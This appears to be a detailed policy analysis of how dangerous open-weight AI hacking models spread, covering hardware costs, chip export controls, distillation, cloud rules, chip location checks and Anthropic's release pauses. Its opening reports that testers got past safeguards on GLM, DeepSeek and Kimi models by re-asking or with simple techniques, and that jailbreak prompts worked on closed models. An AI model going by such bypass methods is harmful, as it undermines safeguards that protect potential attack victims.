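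Safeguards on other open-weight models did little to hinder testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's narrow tasks, the testers asked again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests. Z.ai's two weeks of extra work on GLM-5.3 seem to have achieved little, since Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose both the techniques and the comparison, so the contrast may overstate its models' advantage.

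Prompts can also get past the safeguards of closed models. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on almost any subject, according to The Next Web. xAI and Google can block such a prompt once they learn of it, but Z.ai can do so for GLM-5.2 only on its own service. CAISI's results show how easily someone can misuse GLM-5.2 just by asking. CAISI treats them as a minimum because people who run the weights themselves can remove the safeguards.

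### The hardware that users still need

Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but few people own a machine that can run them. The main obstacle is memory. Most large models now consist of many specialised parts and use only a few of them for each token. Amazon's Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses about 55 billion at a time. This saves a lot of computation, but the machine still has to keep all the parameters in fast memory because any of them could be needed for the next token.

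The memory needed to run a model is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that uses 8 bits, or one byte, and confirmed that the compression did not noticeably harm performance. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model has 750 billion parameters, so the compressed version needs about 750 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes, so the parameters alone fill more than five of them, and the text being processed takes up additional memory. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2.

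H200s usually come in servers of eight. The table assumes one byte per parameter and a rent of $3 per chip per hour, a round figure for illustration.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the parameters | Servers of eight H200s | Rent per hour | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 750 billion | 750 GB | 1 | $24 | About $17,000 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 1,100 GB | 2 | $48 | About $35,000 |
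| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 3 | $72 | About $52,000 |

Ergo's parameters would fill almost all of one server's memory. Newer chips have more memory, so a user would need fewer of them. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits halves the memory needed again, though it can make the model less accurate. Even then, GLM-5.2 would need about 375 gigabytes and Kimi K3 about 1,400, while a top gaming graphics card has 32. A large model can run from a computer's ordinary memory, but too slowly for a long hacking operation to be practical.

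Most users therefore depend on somebody else's computers. They can rent a server and run the model on it, or pay a company that already hosts the model and shares each server among many customers. The second option is much cheaper for occasional use, which is how AISI's network attack with GLM-5.2 could cost $46. Hosted open models are also popular. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, had open weights. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, the most common difficulty with open models was the cost of infrastructure and computing, though only 27% named it.

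A host can filter requests and close accounts, much like the developer of a closed model. But that developer can enforce one policy for everyone, whereas a customer refused by one host of an open-weight model can go to another. Someone who rents a whole server also avoids the host's filters, and needs the server only briefly. At $24 an hour, $1,000 pays for about 42 hours on eight H200s. Having to rent and set up a server can keep out people with no money or no technical skill, but a criminal group can do it for very little money unless compute providers start checking customers who rent a single server.

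Smaller models are also reducing dependence on rented hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. If the largest open-weight models lag by about four months, the wait for a model that runs on a good home computer is at most about eight months longer. Epoch AI's finding is more than a year old and may overstate small models' ability to carry out long tasks. Mozilla's figures for September 2026 show that models that run on less hardware are still less capable. On a general index, the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed one, the best model that ran on a single server was ten points behind, and the best that ran on a single chip was 23 points behind.

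A model can also improve without getting larger. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the improvement to further training. A server that could run GLM-5.2 in June could therefore run its much more dangerous successor in late August.

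## Whether chip and cloud controls slow the spread

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai trained their open-weight models in China while the United States was restricting sales of advanced AI chips there. Their success may mean that the restrictions are easy to get around. It may also mean that these companies would have caught up completely if they could have bought all the chips they wanted.

### What American companies may sell to China

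As of early December 2026, Nvidia and AMD may sell China some powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, if the US government approves each sale. The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remain off limits in practice. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), a seller must show that the export won't reduce supply for American customers, that the Chinese buyer has screening procedures, and that the chips have passed independent testing in the United States.

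The first controls, in October 2022, limited chip performance. Nvidia designed weaker chips to fit under the limits, and the government tightened the limits a year later. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

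U.S. policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 too. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging export applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

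China's government then became stricter than the American government about letting the chips in. It admitted the first H200s in August, for ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Beijing wants to depend less on American technology. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200-class chips to China, but gave no reason (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). If Chinese companies are short of H200s, their own government is at least partly responsible.

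Congress may soon make the rules harder to relax. On 3 December congressional leaders cleared the way to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). It would also give Congress more power over such exports (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026), so a president would find it harder to relax the limits in a deal with Beijing.

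### How many chips China gets

The best evidence on legal sales comes from licence records that the US House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the US government had approved more than 879,000 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent, including their subsidiaries, could each buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory, so the approved chips would equal roughly 4% of the world's AI computing power in May 2026.

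Far fewer have arrived. The records, dated 11 May, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that exports of H200s had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If each cost between $25,000 and $40,000, that is 60,000 to 96,000 chips. Reuters reported that several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, which fits a total in the tens of thousands. It also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At the same prices, these would be worth at least $15 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales figures.

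Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence comes largely from press reports and court cases, which miss smugglers who haven't been caught. Barnett adds that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, so investigators can't find them through the financial and supply-chain data they normally use. The House committee says Nvidia asked to use intermediaries that were possible fronts for smuggling, but an application doesn't show that any chips were smuggled.

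Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries by renting them or installing their own. The US government wrote a new rule against this in November but did not say how much computing was involved (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). Beijing's import limits hint at the possible scale. If Chinese buyers bought all 879,000 approved chips and kept most of them outside the mainland, they would have more than 440,000 abroad, besides any they rented.

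China's own production is growing from a low base. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. On paper, a 910C is about 80% as fast as an H100, so these figures equal roughly 160,000 and 480,000 H100s. Huawei may have missed its target, because China still lacks the best lithography machines and struggles to get enough high-bandwidth memory. Even so, James judged in August that the H200 had arrived too late, because Chinese chips had already taken over the market.

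Together, these figures put China's new supply in 2026 at roughly the equivalent of 230,000 to 880,000 H100s. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The estimate assumes that smugglers brought in 10,000 to 300,000 chips, Huawei made between the 2025 ceiling and its 2026 target, and Nvidia's sales for the year were close to those of its one big quarter. It leaves out rented chips, AMD's sales and smaller Chinese designers.

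### Why the models are closer than the chips

The controls have clearly reduced the number of chips China can buy. Companies asked to sell it about 2.5 million chips that the government had not approved. Those chips have computing power equal to an eighth of the world's AI total, though buyers who expect rationing may ask for more than they need. But the best Chinese models have been only about four to six months behind on public tests.

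The formula for an outsider's delay, (gh)^t = R, shows how surprising this is. The table gives the value of g, the yearly gain from better algorithms, that would produce a five-month lag.

| Leader's advantage (R) | g needed if the follower's computing grows 1.4× a year | g needed if it grows 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10 | 5 |
| 5 times | 34 | 16 |
| 10 times | 179 | 84 |

A threefold advantage fits Epoch AI's best guess of 10 for g, but a tenfold advantage would require a g well above its likely range of 2 to 50. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) attributes 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it covers to the United States and 15% to China, a five-to-one ratio that falls between those two advantages.

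National chip totals probably exaggerate the difference between individual American and Chinese training runs. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers and run experiments, and a Chinese developer can devote a larger share to one important model. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2,048 chips and about two months. Export controls would have to be extremely tight to prevent a project of that size. ByteDance's full allowance of American chips would be enough even for a frontier run with 100,000 chips.

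The gap between Chinese and American models looks small partly because public rankings understate it. Open-weight models do worse on private tests, and American developers have stronger models that they haven't released. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI nevertheless concluded in the spring of 2026 that the performance gap had "effectively closed". Chinese developers can also make progress without breaking any rules, because they learn from published research, hire excellent engineers and have a strong reason to economise on computing.

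The controls can be effective even if the gap is small. Suppose that without them a Chinese developer would have matched the American leader's computing power, and that they cut it to a third of that level. If g is 10, the cut sets the developer back five months according to the table, which is about the whole lag on public tests. The controls may therefore be why American developers are still ahead. But America's earlier start could have produced the same lag, and we can't observe what would have happened without the controls.

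A five-month delay may matter a great deal to an army that wants the better model, but it has done much less to keep hacking tools from criminals, who can now download GLM-5.3. Chip controls limit how many copies of a model a Chinese company can run for its customers, which slows the spread of AI through China's economy and armed forces. But an attacker elsewhere who has downloaded the weights doesn't depend on China's supply of chips.

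### How distillation saves computing

Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher", could explain some of the remaining gap between the chips and the models. Developers often distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

Training on a teacher model's outputs saves the most compute for skills that a model would otherwise learn by trial and error. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem once in every thousand attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. The developer has to generate about 10 million tokens to get one correct solution to train on. With a teacher that succeeds half the time, the developer needs only about 20,000 tokens, or 500 times fewer. If the teacher's output includes its working, the student can also learn from how the teacher broke the problem down.

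Training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, can't replace pretraining. That first stage of training gives a model its general knowledge of language and the world, and it takes far more text. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, the total was 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. But the answers are cheap to obtain, since 32 billion tokens would cost $800,000 at $25 per million.

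These figures also show why such campaigns are hard to detect. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary programmer could easily exceed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared detecting them to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (O'Brien 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). Chan thinks American developers could do better if they shared information about suspicious accounts, and the government could help coordinate this. A developer that acts alone may only push the customer to a competitor.

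### The accusations against Chinese developers

Suspicion of distillation dates back at least to early 2025, when Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to members of Congress, and Anthropic's announcement that month named DeepSeek as one of the three developers.

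On 23 April the White House took up the complaint. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, wrote a memo accusing foreign organisations, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from American models. He promised that the government would work with developers to identify the campaigns, build defences and find ways to punish offenders. The same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill that would allow sanctions against foreign companies that extract "key technical features" from closed American models. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations groundless.

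In July the administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Kratsios defended ordinary distillation, which he said plays "a vital role" in open innovation, and objected only to large, covert campaigns. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said the government might add offenders to the Entity List, whose members can't receive American technology without a licence (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*). OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether the latest Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's.

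The dates limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable. Kimi K3 came out at most two months after Fable 5, and planning and training a model of its size from scratch takes longer than that. Fable's answers could have improved K3 in the last stages of training, when developers teach a model to reason and carry out long tasks, but they can't account for the whole model. Moonshot could have spent longer distilling earlier Claude models.

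K3's test results don't settle the matter either. K3 was much weaker than the best American models at hacking. This could be because it was trained on Fable's outputs, since Fable passed hacking requests to a less capable model, or because its developer worked independently with fewer chips.

In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei claimed that distillation can't bring China level with the United States. This is plausible for a developer that relies on copying, because it can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. But he gave no figures for how much of the gap distillation closes, and Anthropic would gain from a crackdown. A good test would compare two versions of the same model, trained with and without a competitor's answers, but Chinese developers have little reason to publish one. Until somebody does, it is best to treat distillation as one of several reasons the gap is small, and probably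 a more important one for reasoning and programming than for general knowledge.

American companies also use Chinese ideas and models. Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the programming tool Cursor, acknowledged in 2026 that it had based its latest product on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

### What cloud companies have to check

The United States has no general know-your-customer law for cloud companies. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rules under Biden's executive order on AI that would require cloud companies to check foreign customers' identities, but it had not finished them when Trump revoked the order a year later.

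A narrower duty took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centres worldwide that use advanced American chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for diversion, but it exempts American companies there if the seller reports the shipments.

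"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 chips. That is less than 1% of the computing power used for a frontier training run, but it is enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months. A company could get more by renting just under the limit from each of several unrelated data centres. The rule counts "linked" data centres, which share their workloads over a network, together, but separate owners may not know that they have the same customer.

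The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. ByteDance and Alibaba run very large ones. The same chips can train language models, so a data centre that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running, but providers normally can't see a customer's code.

Nobody yet knows how well companies comply. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that don't "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises such businesses, says some of the bureau's claims about whether past arrangements were legal are contestable, so the rule may also face challenges.

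This duty barely affects most reckless actors, because it depends on where a customer's owners are based, regardless of what the customer intends to do. An American start-up that wanted to train a hacking agent would pass, as would a European criminal group that rented a single server to run GLM-5.3. Even a Chinese group could rent that server, because its eight chips are far below the limit.

Governments outside the United States have focused more on developers than on cloud companies. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the European Union's AI Act imposes extra obligations on developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train, while Britain relies on voluntary testing. Neither they nor the United States had an independent technical way to check the figures that developers reported. Ansari thinks individual providers could verify their customers'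 identities without much technical difficulty. It is harder to stop a customer refused by one provider from going to another, or from dividing its work among several countries.

### Training across many small sites

A developer might avoid both chip limits and cloud checks by spreading a training run over many small sites. Communication between the sites makes this difficult. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different data for a few seconds, then all the groups combine their results before continuing.

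If the model has 72 billion parameters and each update takes two bytes per parameter, an update is 144 gigabytes. A fast connection inside a data centre, at 400 gigabits a second, sends this in about three seconds. An office connection at one gigabit a second takes 19 minutes, so chips that exchanged updates after every ten-second training step would be idle almost all the time. Researchers reduce the idle time by letting each site train alone for longer. If the sites combine their results every 500 steps, they compute for 83 minutes between exchanges. They can also compress the updates. However, the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make training less efficient.

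Such runs have grown quickly but remain small compared with frontier runs. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on computers on three continents. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest run of this kind, had 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B needed about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1. A frontier run on 100,000 H100s for 90 days, at 40% of their maximum speed, would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, roughly 650 times as many as Covenant-72B.

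Large companies can already train a model across several of their own data centres, because they can pay for fast private connections. Splitting the work helps them find enough electricity, but it doesn't hide the training, since each site is still huge. The danger to the controls comes from small sites that nobody monitors. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of ten each year, and the volunteers' computing grows 1.4-fold, a run like Covenant-72B could match today's frontier in about two and a half years. But anyone who only wanted today's capabilities could probably have downloaded a model with them long before then.

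Barnett suggests several responses if the technique improves. Governments could monitor smaller clusters or limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, since large models need a lot of memory. Internet providers could look for the regular traffic of a distributed run, and intelligence agencies could look for the people behind it. He concedes that competent adversaries might disguise the traffic, and that monitoring smaller clusters would intrude on many more people.

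### Checking where a chip is

Export licences specify where a chip may go, but the seller usually can't confirm that it stayed there. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering including in the defence bill in November, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them.

One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that nobody should be able to copy. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from a chip less than about 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. If a chip that should be in Singapore is in Beijing, some 4,500 kilometres away, its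 reply to a server in Singapore will take at least about 45 milliseconds.

Checking a chip's location is much simpler than other proposals for controlling AI through hardware. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could estimate where a customer's chips were. A check that the owner can switch off won't stop a smuggler, so the check's secret key and the software that uses it would have to resist tampering. Counting a chip's operations securely is harder still. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and another four years to spread them widely enough. Today's chips can already count their operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and the chip's control software can access them.

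The bill may not require location checks, because it lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections of the buyer's premises. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman has no legal training and was reading the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the department up to a year after the law takes effect to impose the requirement. If Congress passes the bill in December 2026, sellers might not have to comply until the end of 2027. The many millions of chips already in use would be exempt unless their owners exported them again.

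Tamper-resistant hardware would also need checks on its manufacture. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examined one in every thousand, they would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10% chance if there were 100. Aarne and Petrie aim the system at the clusters that train the most powerful models, and accept that malicious users could still get small amounts of computing power outside it.

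A location check also can't show who is using the chip. It would correctly place a server in Malaysia even if a company in Shanghai were training a model on it over the internet. Only the data centre's owner could find that out, by investigating the customer.

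## Whether the gatekeepers keep refusing when refusal is costly

A data centre operator that investigates its customers and finds a reckless one still has to give up that customer's money to refuse them, and the money may go to a competitor. Few gatekeepers have clearly lost a lot by refusing and kept to their decision, and some that refused turn out to have lost little.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model's abilities, its first for a model that customers could not buy. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that the industry needed time to prepare. In *Anthropic's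 Project Glasswing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary.

Anthropic gave up sales to everyone outside Glasswing and, as Quartz (2026) reported, committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it pays only for the computing. The announcement also brought Anthropic a lot of attention. InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit discussion about whether the restriction was mostly marketing, in which people recalled that OpenAI had once withheld GPT-2 on safety grounds. A company also loses less by holding back a model that is very expensive to run, because fewer customers would have bought it. Glasswing is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic will delay a sale than that it will accept a large loss.

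Comparable models were soon on sale. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later the same month, with filters against misuse. It had made a similarly large jump in AISI's hacking tests. Anthropic's own Fable 5 followed about nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, according to Raschka's day counts, but it passed hacking requests to a weaker model. Attackers had no comparable model without effective safeguards until GLM-5.3's weights came out, nearly five months after the announcement.

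Those months were useful if defenders worked quickly. If fixes took two months on average to write and install, and each unfinished fix had the same chance of being finished on any given day, about 65% would have been in place when Fable 5 went on sale and about 90% when GLM-5.3 came out.

### The pauses of November 2026

Amodei announced two further delays on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. The delays affect different people, though some news reports treated them as one.

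Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. It had found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models, according to a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Separately, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

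The release pause keeps existing models from customers, whereas the training delay only postpones having a new model to withhold. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, so those people can't improve the next product in the meantime.

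Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is poor evidence of the delay's cost, especially as rumours were circulating that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic was also well placed to wait. Its Fable 5.2 was already on sale and led Raschka's comparison on 3 December, and customers who wanted a frontier model could still buy one from Anthropic or its competitors. A company that was behind would risk more by pausing.

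Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a pause is real. In response to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would use its chips for post-training instead. Another replied that an insider would expose such an obvious deception. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, access similar to an employee's, so these evaluators may be able to check.

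### Why six weeks may amount to two or three days

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, used a computer model to estimate how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic's staff can still run experiments, look for better algorithms and improve existing models during the six weeks. When pretraining starts in January, it can use what they have learned, so the company makes up much of the lost time. If the estimate is right, a 42-day delay sets back progress towards dangerous capabilities by only about two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay.

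Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A wait after every new model slows progress more than a single wait would, because each delayed model delays the next. Research continues during the wait, since staff can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much the wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

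| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks. Superintelligence: 37 days |
| 60-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence: 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5 to 5 months |

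All these figures come from one model of how AI might speed up its own development, so their agreement doesn't show that the model is right. Lifland stresses that his estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain, but they fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped slower development might provide. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) called the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Lifland judged it less harshly, partly because it would give Anthropic some practice in waiting.

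The two-to-three-day figure applies to Anthropic's own progress and doesn't measure how long the release pause will keep a dangerous model from reckless customers. It also leaves out the main purpose of the pause, which is to improve security. If better security prevents someone from stealing the weights, the six-week pause could matter far more than the figure suggests.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can develop it safely. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term.

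### The dispute with the Pentagon

The best evidence that Anthropic will accept a serious loss comes from a dispute with the US government. In July 2025 the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the government from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

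Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a later court opinion to describe what happened next. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. Its prohibitions mattered wherever the law allowed a use that the company did not, or where the two sides read the law differently, even though the department would have said it had no wish to break the law.

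On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defence contractors could also no longer use Claude for Pentagon work, so Anthropic stood to lose much more than one contract.

Competitors were ready to take Anthropic's place. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted use for all lawful purposes in classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI's contract also allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. On paper, these terms were close to Anthropic's two limits, but OpenAI tied them to existing law and policy, whereas Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold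 whatever the law allowed.

Anthropic went to court instead of giving way. The Pentagon had relied on two legal powers, so the company brought two cases. In August, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

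Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. A developer's control over a closed model lets it stop a reckless customer, but the court accepted that same control as a reason for a customer to go elsewhere. Other buyers who fear a refusal may prefer a more compliant supplier, or an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

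Anthropic gave up a large contract and kept refusing after a competitor took the work, which is clear evidence against the prediction that gatekeepers will give in when refusal becomes expensive. But the refusal at most kept one company's models out of two uses. The Pentagon could still get powerful AI from OpenAI, xAI and others, depending on what they were willing to sell.

### Promises that depend on competitors

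Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon was firmer than its written safety policy. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they intend to have in place before training or releasing a more capable model. Between 2025 and 2026, leading developers made parts of these promises depend on what their competitors do.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind likewise warned in its framework, revised two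 months earlier, that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026, the day of Amodei's meeting with Hegseth, Anthropic published a version without that unconditional promise. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Time reported that the company would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The pretraining delay nine months later fits that description, since Anthropic was ahead.

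Developers have a reasonable case for such clauses. A company that keeps strict safeguards on a dangerous capability when a competitor already sells it without them loses customers and protects few people. It may also lose its influence as a leading developer. Anthropic's earlier promise could have required it to stop while less careful companies carried on.

The clauses can also spread one company's failure to the rest. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of relaxing a safeguard for their own reasons. If all five have a clause and always use it, they all relax as soon as one does, so each developer's chance of relaxing rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. OpenAI's conditions should make this less likely than the example suggests, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. It would have to judge a competitor's safeguards from outside, when it had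 a financial reason to find them inadequate.

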